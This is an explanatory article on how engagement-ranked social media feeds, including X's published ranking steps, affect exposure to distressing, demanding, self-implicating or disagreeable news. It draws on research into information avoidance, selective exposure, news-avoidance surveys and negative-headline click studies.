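# How engagement-driven feeds affect people's exposure to difficult information

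## What is difficult information, and how does a feed choose what to show?

Social media apps, video apps and many news sites use software called recommender systems to select items from a large pool and rank them for each user. The ranked list is the feed. Many large platforms rank items largely by engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time that the software predicts each item will get. People often skip material that upsets them, tires them or contradicts their beliefs, but some kinds of bad news attract them. Ranking by engagement can therefore move unpleasant material either down or up a feed.

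Suppose a user of an engagement-driven feed scrolls past a long report on a famine within a second or so, then watches a comedy clip to the end. The platform records both actions but not the reasons for them. The user may have found the report's photograph unbearable, already read about the famine, planned to return to the report another time, or not cared. The platform records the same quick scroll in each case and uses it to help decide what to show the user later.

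### Four kinds of difficult information

Difficult information is material that people have reason to know but that distresses them, takes effort to follow, criticizes their conduct or contradicts their views.

- Distressing material causes fear, grief or disgust. The famine report belongs here, and so does footage from a bombed hospital.
- Demanding material takes effort. An article on how a pension reform changes what people of different ages will receive may upset nobody and still lose most of its readers by the third paragraph.
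- Self-implicating material reflects badly on something the reader does. A smoker with small children comes across a study of second-hand smoke.
- Disagreeable material contradicts what the reader already thinks. Someone who campaigned for a rent cap meets evidence that the cap reduced the number of flats to let.

One item can be difficult in several of these ways at once. The famine report is distressing and long, and a reader who voted to cut food aid may also find it self-implicating and disagreeable.

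The definition excludes a lot of unpleasant material because it covers only information people "have reason to know." A clip of a stranger's fatal car crash, for example, is distressing, but almost nobody needs to see it. No definition settles who should decide what others have reason to know, and people disagree about it.

"Difficult" doesn't mean "negative", because people can react in opposite ways to the four kinds. A frightening video may hold the attention of people who would never finish the pension article, even though that article contains no bad news. A story about a scandal in a party the reader despises is negative in tone, but easy to follow and rather enjoyable. Reactions can also differ within one kind. On average, people choose political stories they agree with, but they may well click on an opponent's view if it is outrageous enough. So counting gloomy words in headlines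 doesn't measure difficulty, and a finding that negative posts do well in a feed doesn't show how well the famine report does.

### How the software builds a feed

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a recommender as an algorithm that chooses which items to display from a large set. *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide for platforms and policymakers by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, follows that account and divides the work into four stages: removing items that break the platform's rules, gathering candidates, ranking them, and adjusting the order afterwards. For the famine report, a slightly finer division is useful: gathering, predicting, scoring, applying rules, showing and recording. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, so readers can follow the steps there.

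The feed first gathers a pool of posts, because no platform can examine every post for every user. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the 2023 version of X's system gathered roughly 1,500 posts per request, about half of them from accounts the user follows. In the notes to its May 2026 code release, X (2026) describes two main sources. One holds recent posts from followed accounts. The other searches the rest of the platform. It converts the user's past engagement and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The famine report therefore gets into the pool fairly easily if the user follows the newspaper that published it. Otherwise, its chances depend mostly on how closely it resembles what the user has engaged with before.

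Before ranking posts, X removes duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts, posts containing words the user has muted, and posts the user has already seen. Removing seen posts makes sense for jokes, but it also means that a user who planned to return to a famine report in the evening will have to look for it.

X's model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. These include liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, dwelling (pausing on a post), pressing "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, borrows a description of most social media rankers as estimating how people like this user have engaged with posts like this one. The prediction draws on other people's behaviour as well as the user's own. If similar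 users tended to scroll past famine reports, that counts against the next one, even for someone who would have read it.

The software then weights each predicted action and combines the predictions into a single score. The company sets the weights and can change them. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* reports that X cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026. Blocking, muting and reporting count against a post, which X says pushes down "content the user would likely dislike". That aim is reasonable for spam and abuse but more awkward for difficult information, because people dislike some of it for the same reasons that it is difficult.

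X's model also scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a serious report doesn't score higher because the rest are jokes. Separate rules adjust for the feed as a whole. One lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. After the top posts are selected, a final filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent images. Other platforms also make adjustments at this stage, and a typical purpose is to avoid repetitive types of content or sources, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

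Finally, the app shows the feed and records what the user does with it. This record becomes part of the engagement history that the model uses for the next request. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, scoring is the step that most affects how much exposure a candidate gets, while the earlier steps mainly control which candidates are in the pool.

The pool of posts a feed chooses from also changes, because the people who post watch what does well. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, describes the spread of information as a result of both design and behaviour, with platform designers, users and creators all adapting. One of its examples is that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Similarly, a newspaper whose famine reports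 get little attention could publish fewer of them or present them differently.

### Engagement, attention and preference

Engagement is recorded behaviour that a platform counts as interest. Attention is broader and includes noticing or reading an item, whether or not the user visibly reacts. Someone who reads a headline about a famine, puts the phone away and thinks about it for ten minutes has given it a good deal of attention, but the platform may have logged only a two-second pause.

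*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) is about ranking that builds understanding across political divides. Ovadya and Thorburn prefer to say that ranking systems allocate attention rather than distribute content, because attention is finite. A feed has limited slots, so a comedy clip can take one that a famine report could have had. The two researchers grant that engagement is often an effective proxy for what people want, but argue that ranking by it can encourage creators to make misleading, outrageous or addictive material.

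Some signals are better proxies than others. The Knight-Georgetown Institute sorts signals by how deliberate they are, how much effort they take, how clear their meaning is, and whether the user states the preference or the platform infers it. Watching something for a long time takes effort and may reflect a deliberate choice, but the institute classes watch time as ambiguous, along with clicks, likes, shares and comments. People comment on things they hate, for example. The institute classes survey answers and user settings as clear.

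Economists have long distinguished between revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person does, and stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. The user's behavior on the morning commute suggests a preference for comedy over the famine report. If asked that evening which of the two they would want a feed to include, the same user might choose the famine report, or both.

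Platforms have known for years that people can engage with content they don't like. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content the closer it gets to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He called the pattern natural, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which quotes the passage, objects that ranking itself shapes what creators make and so what people engage with. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reported on a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed treats outrage as interest.

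The preferences people state are not necessarily their true ones. Their survey answers are influenced by the sort of person they would like to be, and it is easier to want to have read about a famine than to read about it. But a system that learns only from behaviour cannot detect that wish.

A group that includes members of Instagram's policy staff argues in Lawfare that this picture is too crude, because recommenders also use survey responses, the freshness of a post and other signals, and companies that want their platforms to last must think beyond engagement. The group has an obvious interest in saying so, but surveys can feed into ranking, and the Knight-Georgetown group describes how. The weight given to surveys varies. X's list of fifteen predicted actions does not include survey answers. Users can tell X directly that a post is unwelcome, but the closest action on the list to asking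 for more posts like it is following the author.

### Selective exposure, and what it leaves out

Research on what people choose to read is much older than the feed, and most of it concerns disagreement. *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), by the psychologist Leon Festinger, is the usual starting point. Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, or dissonance, when two of their beliefs clash or when a belief clashes with something they have done. One way they try to reduce it is by controlling what they learn. According to the theory, someone who has just bought a car would look for praise of that model and avoid reviews that favour a rival. Researchers came to call this selective exposure.

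*Selective Exposure to Information* (Sears and Freedman, 1967) reviewed the experiments and found no general preference for information that supported people's views. People did encounter more information they agreed with, but this could happen without their choosing it, through their jobs, education and friends, a pattern the paper called de facto selectivity. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) later pooled 91 studies and did find a moderate preference for information that people agreed with, of about a third of a standard deviation.

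People can also prefer information that supports their opinions without strongly avoiding information that challenges them. In *Echo Chambers Online?* (2009), R. Kelly Garrett tracked 727 readers of two partisan news sites and found that they were more likely to open a story they expected to support their opinions, but only marginally less likely to open one they expected to challenge them.

Recommender systems blur the distinction between choosing information and encountering it, because they use people's past choices to select what to show them next. In *Understanding How News Recommender Systems Influence Selective Exposure*, Seddik, Knudsen and colleagues (2023) sort the literature into three positions. Some researchers hold that news recommenders increase selective exposure. Others hold that selective exposure occurs on these services but comes from tendencies users already had. Still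 others hold that designers can build recommenders that reduce it. Seddik and colleagues think all three can be right under different conditions.

Their own experiment shows how narrow the usual measure is. They built a mock news site and recorded what 744 American participants clicked on or saved for later. To decide whether an article matched a participant's politics, they took political stories from the *Washington Post* with a party's name in the headline and compared that party with the participant's own. This is a sensible way to study partisan choice, but a famine report with no party in its headline could have appeared on the site only as filler, so the experiment could not measure a reader's reluctance to look at starving children.

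A feed can therefore avoid difficulty without avoiding disagreement, and vice versa. One feed might give equal space to both parties but show nothing sad, long or uncomfortable. Another might show only grim, detailed reporting from one political side. Much of the best-known research on filter bubbles (feeds that close people in with like-minded content) finds that recommenders leave people's political balance unchanged, but we can't infer from that whether they show people less news about, say, a famine.

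### Where people get their news

These questions mattered less when most people got their news from a newspaper or a television bulletin, where an editor set the same order for everyone. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), based on a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets, found that 54% use social media and video networks for news. This is the first time these networks have been the most widely used source, ahead of television (52%) and news organisations' own websites and apps (51%). They are the main source for 30% of people, up from 22% five years earlier, and the only source for 12%, double the share in 2020.

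Social media and video networks have only a small lead, and most people still use several news sources. Their use for news has been roughly stable since 2020, and they moved ahead mostly because television lost 13 points and news sites lost 12. The Reuters Institute calls this a drift rather than a shift, and notes that an online survey slightly over-represents online habits. The 54% is also not limited to people who get news from a ranked feed, because the platforms in the survey include WhatsApp, where news often arrives in messages from friends.

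How people come across news on these platforms bears most directly on their exposure to difficult information. X and YouTube are the only networks that more than half of their users consider useful for getting news. On Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, most people say they generally see news only when they are online for other reasons. Facebook is also the most widely used of the networks for news, at 43%, with Instagram at 26% and TikTok at 20%. Someone who opens a newspaper's app has decided to look at the news and will probably pass a report on a famine on the front page, whereas a person who opens Instagram to see a friend's holiday photographs will see that report only if a friend sends it or the software shows it.

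Companies can change how often that happens. Facebook's owner, Meta, said in 2025 that it would increase the amount of news on the platform. Use of Facebook for news had been declining slowly for years, but it rose in 2026. The Reuters Institute thinks Meta's decision may be part of the reason.

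## Why do people avoid information that is free and useful?

People sometimes avoid information that matters to them, even when it is free and would help them make a decision. Economists and psychologists call this information avoidance. Someone who scrolls past a famine report may be doing this, or may simply not care about famines. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) reviewed research from both fields in *Information Avoidance*.

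Avoidance is a puzzle for standard decision theory, in which information is valuable only if it improves decisions. Anyone who gets free information and finds it useless can ignore it and be no worse off. So nobody should turn it down, except where ignorance brings a strategic advantage. For instance, a union leader in pay talks might not ask the members whether they would accept the first offer, so that the managers cannot count on them to accept it.

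To illustrate the theory, suppose a person has a 10% chance of carrying a disease that does 90 points of harm if untreated. Treatment prevents that harm but does 10 points of its own, even to someone who doesn't have the disease. Without a test, the average harm is 10 points with treatment and 9 without it (10% of 90), so the person does nothing. With a free test, the person gets treated only after a positive result, and the average harm falls to 1 point. The test is therefore worth 8 points. It would be worth nothing if there were no treatment, but under the theory its value can never be negative.

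Golman and colleagues add that beliefs can feel good or bad whether or not they affect a decision. Suppose that knowing about the disease is more distressing than suspecting it, and ignore the relief of a clear result. The extra distress comes only one time in ten, so it has to exceed 80 points before the test does this person more harm than good. Without a treatment, any extra distress is enough. This fits a study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi (2004), described in the review, in which between 33% and 47% of people wanted a test for an untreatable condition, and between 80% and 93% wanted one when a treatment existed.

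A lot of news is like the disease without a treatment. A reader of the famine report can give money but can't end the famine, so even mild distress may outweigh the report's usefulness to them.

### Ways of not knowing

Golman and colleagues count a case as active avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would decline it even if it were free. Most scrolling is hard to classify by this standard. A user who scrolls past a headline about a famine knows the report exists, but reading it takes time, and the user might have read it on a less busy day.

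Some people will pay not to receive information. Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants test results for two types of herpes virus. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for one type, and 16% did so for the other, which most participants considered more serious.

People can also receive information without paying attention to it. Brock and Balloun (1967) played recorded speeches through static that listeners could clear by repeatedly pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to clear the static from a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than from one affirming it, and non-smokers did the opposite.

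People who take in unwelcome information can still resist its conclusion. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each group judged the study that contradicted its view to be worse research. People can also forget what they would rather not know. In experiments by Shu and Gino (2012), participants who cheated on a task later recalled less of a moral code than those who hadn't cheated, even when the researchers paid them to remember it.

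Clicks and viewing time can show that people didn't open a report or pay attention to it, but not that they refused to believe it or conveniently forgot it. The platform will count a user as interested even if they read a whole report on a famine and decide that the aid agency must have exaggerated.

### Distress, and the investors who don't look

There is good evidence that people avoid bad news about themselves, although negative headlines can attract clicks. Some of the best evidence comes from investors. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found that people logged in to their retirement accounts more often on days when the stock market had risen, a pattern called the ostrich effect. Sicherman and colleagues (2016) followed a very large sample of Americans with workplace retirement accounts for two years and found that logins fell by 9.5% after market declines.

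An account page takes the same effort to open on a good day as on a bad one, so effort can't explain why investors log in more after the market rises. The researchers also didn't have to rely on what investors told them. Investors may log in after a rise for practical reasons, such as selling at a profit, but weekend logins make that less likely as a full explanation. Account figures don't change at weekends because the market is closed, so an investor learns nothing from a second look. Yet these repeat logins depended even more on whether the market had risen than weekday logins did, which suggests that investors enjoyed looking at gains they already knew about.

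Investors who avoided looking in 2007 also tended to avoid looking in 2008, although the markets behaved very differently in those two years.

Even people who already suspect a loss may avoid having it confirmed. Golman and Loewenstein have suggested that new information draws attention to a belief, and that a belief affects people's feelings more while they are thinking about it. This could explain why a reader who knows there is a famine still doesn't want to see the photographs. The investors' reaction was modest, though, since they still logged in about 90% as often as usual after a decline.

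People may also misjudge what they gain by not knowing. Smith and colleagues (2009) followed patients for six months after surgery that gave them an artificial opening for the bowel. Patients whose opening was permanent gradually became about as happy as the general population. Patients whose opening might be reversed started out slightly happier but became steadily less so. The study wasn't about avoidance, and these patients had no way to resolve their uncertainty. Still, the results suggest that it can be easier to get used to a bad outcome that is certain than to uncertainty.

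### Self-image, and the click that nobody has to make

Some information is unwelcome because it makes selfishness harder to excuse. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested this with a game. A participant chooses between option A, which pays the participant $6, and option B, which pays $5. The choice also affects a partner, but the participant doesn't know how. In one version, the partner gets $1 from A and $5 from B. In the other, those amounts are reversed. The participant can find out which version applies for free and in private.

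Only 56% of participants chose to see their partner's payoffs. More participants took the $6 than in a game that displayed those payoffs automatically. Those who didn't look could take the extra dollar without knowing whether it cost their partner money.

The meta-analysis *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu and colleagues, pools the results of earlier studies that used variations of this experiment, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. It found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. The option to remain ignorant reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points compared with giving people the information.

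Some of the 40% may have been in a hurry or indifferent to their partner, rather than looking for an excuse. Vu and colleagues say only that the evidence is consistent with people seeking excuses to keep a good opinion of themselves. Experiments by Grossman and van der Weele, which Golman and colleagues describe, help separate excuse-making from indifference. More people looked at the partner's payoffs when they could do so after choosing than when they had to do so beforehand. People who didn't care would have no reason to look at either time, whereas those who wanted an excuse would have a good reason to wait, because after choosing they could look without being obliged to give up a dollar.

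Information may influence even the people who avoid it. Woolley and Risen (2015) asked participants to imagine deciding whether to order a slice of cake, and 62.7% said they would rather not know how many calories it had. The researchers gave everyone a calorie count anyway, and a high count put people off ordering, including those who hadn't wanted to know. The cake was hypothetical, but the result suggests that shoppers might skip a report on the factory that makes their favourite brand of shirt because they expect to find it persuasive.

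The 40% figure from the games doesn't apply to feeds. The games involve small sums, and players must answer a direct on-screen question about whether to look. People using a feed can avoid information without refusing it, because the next post is already there.

### Effort

Someone who stops reading an article about pension reform may have nothing to fear from it. Golman and colleagues wouldn't call this active avoidance if the reader was only saving time and attention for something else. It still matters for a feed, because the reader leaves the article either way.

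David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, asked whether mental effort feels bad, as many theories assume. They combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people worked on 358 tasks and then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task was. Frustration rose by about 0.85 points with each additional point of mental effort. This relationship held for people with and without a university education and for many types of task, though it was somewhat weaker in studies from Asia. David and colleagues concluded that mental effort is inherently unpleasant.

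Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, consider it premature to conclude that it is. They argue that the question about effort measures how difficult a task was, not how intensely people thought. They add that the tasks may not have included any thinking that people started of their own accord, which should be pleasant according to theories of intrinsic motivation. David and colleagues themselves ask why millions of people play chess if effort feels so bad.

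Grund and colleagues' point about self-chosen thinking applies to news, since nobody assigns people articles to read in their spare time. But a feed is a mixed case, because the user chooses to open the app and the software selects the article. Someone who sees an article about pension reform between two comedy clips hadn't planned to think about pensions.

A task can also take effort without being unpleasant. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding memory task, effort and discomfort were partly correlated, but only discomfort predicted whether people were willing to do the task again. If reading works the same way, a demanding article could keep its readers as long as they don't find the effort unpleasant. No settled theory predicts when that will happen, and a review by Otto et al. (2026) reports that neuroscientists still don't agree on why mental effort feels burdensome.

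### Disagreement

In their meta-analysis, Hart, Albarracín and colleagues also tested what makes the preference for agreeable information stronger or weaker. They distinguished a motive to defend one's views from a motive to be accurate. The preference was stronger among closed-minded people, and for views that people held with conviction or connected with their values. It reversed when the opposing information was useful for a goal people had. For example, a campaigner for a rent cap who has to debate a landlord next week has good reason to read the evidence against the cap.

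Studies that offer people a choice between agreeable and disagreeable material can't easily show whether people are drawn to one or avoiding the other. Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) came closer by giving people a financial reason to read the other side's arguments. A majority on each side of the American debate over same-sex marriage gave up a chance to win extra money to avoid reading them. *Selective exposure bias predicts views on diversity over time* describes a version of the test about Spanish support for refugees. Participants could read eight arguments against their own view for a chance to win 10 euros, or eight in favour of it for a chance to win 7.

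This avoidance looks stronger than the marginal effect Garrett found among readers of partisan news sites. Much of the difference may be because the Spanish participants had to read all eight arguments and answer a question about each, whereas Garrett's readers could leave a story after a paragraph. A feed is more like Garrett's setting, because people can leave it even more easily.

People sometimes accept bad news readily when it supports their opinions. Sunstein and colleagues (2016) gave Americans an estimate of how much the United States would warm by 2100, then a second estimate that was either higher (worse news) or lower (better news). People who strongly believed in climate change revised their own estimates more after the worse news, which supported their opinion. People with a weak belief lowered theirs after the better news but didn't change them after the worse news, which contradicted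 their opinion.

### Serious films for later, light ones for tonight

The same person may avoid difficult material now but choose it for next week. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) asked people to pick films from a list of 24, some light and some serious, such as *Schindler's List*. About two-thirds of those choosing for the same evening picked a light film, while most of those choosing for a week or more ahead picked a serious one.

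Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman found a similar pattern among real customers in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), which analysed four months of records from an online DVD rental company. Customers kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, longer than films they simply wanted to watch, such as action films. They returned two films in the reverse of the order they had rented them about 12% of the time overall, and were slightly more likely to do so if they had rented the more serious film first. The tendency to keep serious films longer weakened as customers gained experience with the service.

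These studies don't show whether people's plans or their later choices better reflect what they really want. A person who plans to watch a film about the Holocaust on Thursday but watches a comedy instead may have overestimated how willing they would be to watch it, or may just have had a bad day at work. Serious films are also often both sad and demanding, so the results don't show whether people are avoiding distress or effort.

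They do show that people choose differently depending on when they choose, and people using a feed are nearly always choosing for the present moment. Software that learned film tastes only from what people watched on the night would undervalue *Schindler's List*, which the same people would have been more likely to order a week earlier.

### How many people avoid the news?

The Reuters Institute asks people in its annual survey, "Do you find yourself actively trying to avoid news these days?" In 2026, 42% said they sometimes or often did, up from 29% in 2017. The institute describes the 2026 figure as essentially unchanged from the year before, when its *Overview and key findings 2025 Digital News Report* (2025) reported 40%.

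The long-term rise in news avoidance doesn't seem to be due to the survey adding countries over the years, which could by itself have raised the average. The Reuters Institute's *Understanding young news audiences at a time of rapid change* compares years using only countries that were in the survey every year. Between 2017 and 2025, avoidance rose 12 points both among people aged 18 to 24, from 30% to 42%, and among those aged 55 and over, from 25% to 37%.

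Countries differ far more than age groups do. In 2026, at least 60% of people in Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Turkey said they avoided the news, compared with 11% in Japan the year before. Two of the largest increases in 2026 were in Denmark (7 points) and Norway (9 points), where avoidance has traditionally been low. The institute thinks the crisis over Greenland, which escalated during the survey, probably played a part. Norwegian media had also covered two scandals involving Crown Princess Mette-Marit very heavily. Both explanations are plausible guesses, since the survey can't show what the rates would have been without these events.

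The reasons people give for avoiding the news overlap with the motives in the experiments. Both old and young avoiders most often say that the news worsens their mood. *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?* (Singh, 2026), a short summary of the 2025 results, reports that 39% gave this reason, 31% felt worn out by the amount of news, 30% thought there was too much coverage of war and conflict, and 29% thought there was too much about politics. People could evidently give more than one reason, and the percentages are probably shares of news avoiders, not of everyone surveyed.

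Young people are more likely to avoid the news because it takes effort to understand. Among news avoiders aged 18 to 24, 15% said the news was too difficult to understand, compared with 5% of those aged 55 and over. One young British man told researchers that anyone who came to Brexit late would "have to look everything up from scratch". Younger people were also more likely to say they felt powerless over problems such as climate change, or that the news had little to do with their lives.

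### Avoidance or lack of interest?

People may read little news because they find it dull or because they find it unbearable. The Reuters Institute distinguishes consistent avoiders, who typically have low interest in news and less education, from selective avoiders, who feel overloaded and protect themselves by limiting news at certain times or on certain topics. Only selective avoiders clearly fit the idea of information avoidance. They include people who follow the war in Ukraine closely but put their phones away after dinner.

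Interest in news has fallen as well. Across 46 countries and territories, the share of people who say they are very or extremely interested dropped from 59% in 2021 to just under 46% in 2026. The institute describes avoidance as a corollary of falling interest. But avoidance can rise while interest stays level. In Ireland, according to Dublin City University, 54% of people said in 2026 that they were very or extremely interested in news, about the same as a year earlier. Almost half said they were actively trying to avoid it, the highest rate on record there.

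A feed may need to respond differently to readers who have no interest in a subject and readers who avoid it because it distresses them. Someone with no interest in pensions may need a reason to care about them, while someone who cares about a famine but can't face another photograph may need a report without photographs, or a day without news of it.

Surveys are a limited guide to how many people are in each position. The Reuters Institute calls news avoidance "as much an attitude as a behaviour", because people can say they are trying to avoid the news while still reading a lot of it. People also decide for themselves what counts as news and what "sometimes" means. Someone who has no interest in the news and never comes across it has nothing to avoid, and might truthfully answer "no". Nordicom, a Nordic media research centre, points out that the survey also leaves out people without internet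 access.

The reasons people give for avoiding information are even harder to take at face value. People are much more comfortable telling a survey that the news is depressing than that they skipped a report on factory conditions because it might have spoiled their enjoyment of a new shirt. Those who avoid information to protect their self-image may not admit it even to themselves. Surveys are therefore likely to undercount this motive.

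## When do people turn towards unpleasant material instead?

The journalists' saying "if it bleeds, it leads" assumes that people want to read about crime and disaster. Some evidence supports this, even though investors log in less after a market fall and 42% of people say they avoid the news. The best supporting evidence comes from Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 that grew extremely fast by writing headlines people found hard not to click.

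### Upworthy's headline experiments

Upworthy often asked its editors to propose 25 headlines for a single story. The site then tested the most promising ones by showing them to different visitors at random and counting the clicks. The story was the same, so a reliable difference in clicks had to come from how the site presented it. In one test, a headline asked readers to imagine being raped at work while their boss tried to silence them, and 0.92% of the people who saw it clicked. Another headline for the same story asked supporters of the troops to give up 12 minutes, and 0.21% clicked.

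Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained the records of 22,743 such tests, covering about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks. Many tests varied only the picture, so the analysis used 12,448 tests with 53,699 different headlines. The researchers counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

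The 2.3% is a relative increase. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would raise clicks from 1,390 to about 1,422 per 100,000 people. The effect is small, but there is little doubt that it exists in these data. Robertson and colleagues published their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data they tested them on, so they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the best result. The effect is also surprising because Upworthy advertised itself as a source of positive news.

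The effect was strongest for stories about government and the economy, which otherwise drew relatively few clicks. A gloomy headline might therefore help an article on pension reform more than it would help a celebrity interview.

The researchers also scored the headlines for particular emotions. They had predicted that sadness, fear and anger would all attract clicks, but only sadness clearly did. Each standard deviation increase in the share of sad words in a headline raised the odds of a click by 0.7%, while the same increase in fearful words lowered the odds by 0.7%. Angry words had no clear effect, though a small one remains possible.

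### Does bad news win clicks everywhere?

After Robertson and colleagues published their analysis, Matias (2024), who had helped make Upworthy's records public, reported that 22% of the tests probably hadn't properly randomized which headline each visitor saw. The likely cause was a temporary copy of the website, which for about six months may have shown everyone the same headline for a while and then switched everyone to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results.

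Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, independently reproduced both findings with the original method. When they replaced the dictionary with two large language models to assess what the headlines meant, negative headlines still attracted more clicks, but positive ones no longer attracted fewer. Counting words is a crude way to measure tone. The second most common "positive" word in the original analysis was "pretty", which can also intensify a negative word, as in "pretty awful".

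*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* analysed more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms and found no average effect of negative language on engagement. Negative headlines did better on some platforms and worse on others, and differences in content didn't explain why. Five further experiments with 8,369 participants suggested that the effect depends on what readers want from the news. Readers looking for credible information suspected that negative headlines were meant to manipulate them, which put them off even when the topic was important to society. Negative wording could make a story more appealing to readers looking for enjoyment.

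This might explain Upworthy's results if most of its visitors came to be entertained, but the archive doesn't record why they came. The 2.3% is best taken as a finding about one site's visitors between 2013 and 2015. A lurid headline could have the opposite effect on a reader who goes to a newspaper to learn about a famine.

Readers also differ in how strongly they favour negative news. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed the choices of roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found that these differences lasted. An average preference close to zero can therefore result from some readers seeking out bad news while others avoid it.

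### Clicking on bad news while avoiding the news

People may still be avoiding the news even where negative headlines get more clicks. Upworthy's tests compared different headlines for the same story, not a story about a famine with a comedy clip, or reading the news with going for a walk. They also didn't include people who had given up on news sites altogether. Someone can visit a news site half as often as last year because it is depressing and still click on the grimmer headline once there.

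When people choose between news stories, they sometimes prefer positive ones. Andersen and Shehata (2025), in *Challenging the Spiral of Negativity*, repeatedly offered participants a choice of stories about Swedish schools, some with a positive emphasis and some with a negative one. Participants preferred the positive stories, although the researchers had expected the negative ones to be more popular. People who already thought badly of the schools were more likely to choose negative stories, so readers may find a negative story about schools agreeable when it matches their existing view.

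*The Paradox of Negative News* proposes that people are attracted to negative news and avoid it at different times. In the experiment, people used an imitation social media feed containing real news. They were more likely to engage with negative items at first, but this difference faded after a few seconds. Engagement with positive news declined less. The result fits the idea that bad news attracts attention briefly and then becomes tiring, although a change over a few seconds can't show why someone stops following the news for a month.

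Clicks also don't measure how much of a story people read or how they felt. In Upworthy's archive, a visitor who closed a story after one sentence counts the same as one who read every word. Robertson and colleagues point out that a preference for headlines with negative words doesn't mean that readers felt worse while reading them.

### Threat, outrage and sadness

A popular way to reconcile these findings is to divide unpleasant material by its effect on the reader. On this account, material that conveys threat or outrage attracts people because it is arousing, meaning it puts the body on alert. People pass over sad material because it doesn't do this, and they also pass over material that is complex or reflects badly on them. If so, people would choose a furious argument about who caused a famine over a report on the famine itself.

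The most direct test of the role of arousal is *Linguistic Drivers of Content Consumption*, which looked at how far people read. A web-traffic monitoring company supplied records of how far readers scrolled in 649,129 article visits, across nine sites covering news, business, sport and lifestyle. The researchers used these to estimate how the wording of each paragraph affected the chance that a reader would go on to the next, after allowing for the paragraph's topic, its length and how much the person had already read.

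In their theory, whether people keep reading depends on uncertainty as well as arousal. Anxiety is arousing and makes people want to know what will happen, so anxious language should keep them reading. Anger is also arousing, but angry people tend to feel sure of what they are angry about, so they have less reason to continue. Sadness is low in arousal and should make people stop reading. The results followed that order, and follow-up experiments supported the proposed roles of arousal and uncertainty.

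Clicks on Upworthy don't show the same pattern:

| Language | Clicking on a headline (Robertson and colleagues) | Reading on to the next paragraph (*Linguistic Drivers of Content Consumption*) |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | More likely | Less likely |
| Fearful or anxious | Less likely | More likely |
| Angry | No clear effect | Slightly more likely |
| Complex | Slightly less likely | Less likely |

For sadness and fear, the two sets of results point in opposite directions. They come from different sites and years and use different ways of scoring emotion, which may explain part of the contrast. It is also plausible that people open a story and finish it for different reasons. A sad headline can make readers curious about what happened. One that Upworthy tested, about a little girl looking at cartoons, ended "But It Still Crushed Me", and it drew more clicks than the three alternatives. Readers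 may have less reason to continue once they find out what was so crushing. A frightening headline may deter some people from clicking, while those who do click may read on to learn whether they are safe.

The effects on reading were modest. Readers were around 14% more likely to finish an article if its anxious language was one standard deviation higher, while sad language reduced the likelihood by nearly as much. Still, 91% of readers got through a very sad paragraph about a tourist who died of smallpox in New York in 1947, compared with 94% for a cheerful one about a museum exhibition of ocean art. On this evidence, a sad headline might bring people to the famine report, and a sad opening might then lose only a few of them.

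The case that complexity puts people off is stronger, because studies of both clicking and reading support it. *Linguistic Drivers of Content Consumption* found that readers were around 25% more likely to finish articles whose words and sentences were shorter by a similar statistical margin. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) analysed more than 30,000 headline experiments from the *Washington Post* and Upworthy and found that readers preferred simpler headlines. In a follow-up experiment, members of the public skipped the complex headlines and paid more attention to the simple ones. Journalists and other professional writers didn't show this pattern, so the editor of the pension article may not notice that its headline is too complex.

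However, these studies measured how difficult the wording was, and simple words can describe a demanding subject. For example, "Your pension will fall if you retire before 67" is easy to read, but deciding whether to retire at 65 is still hard.

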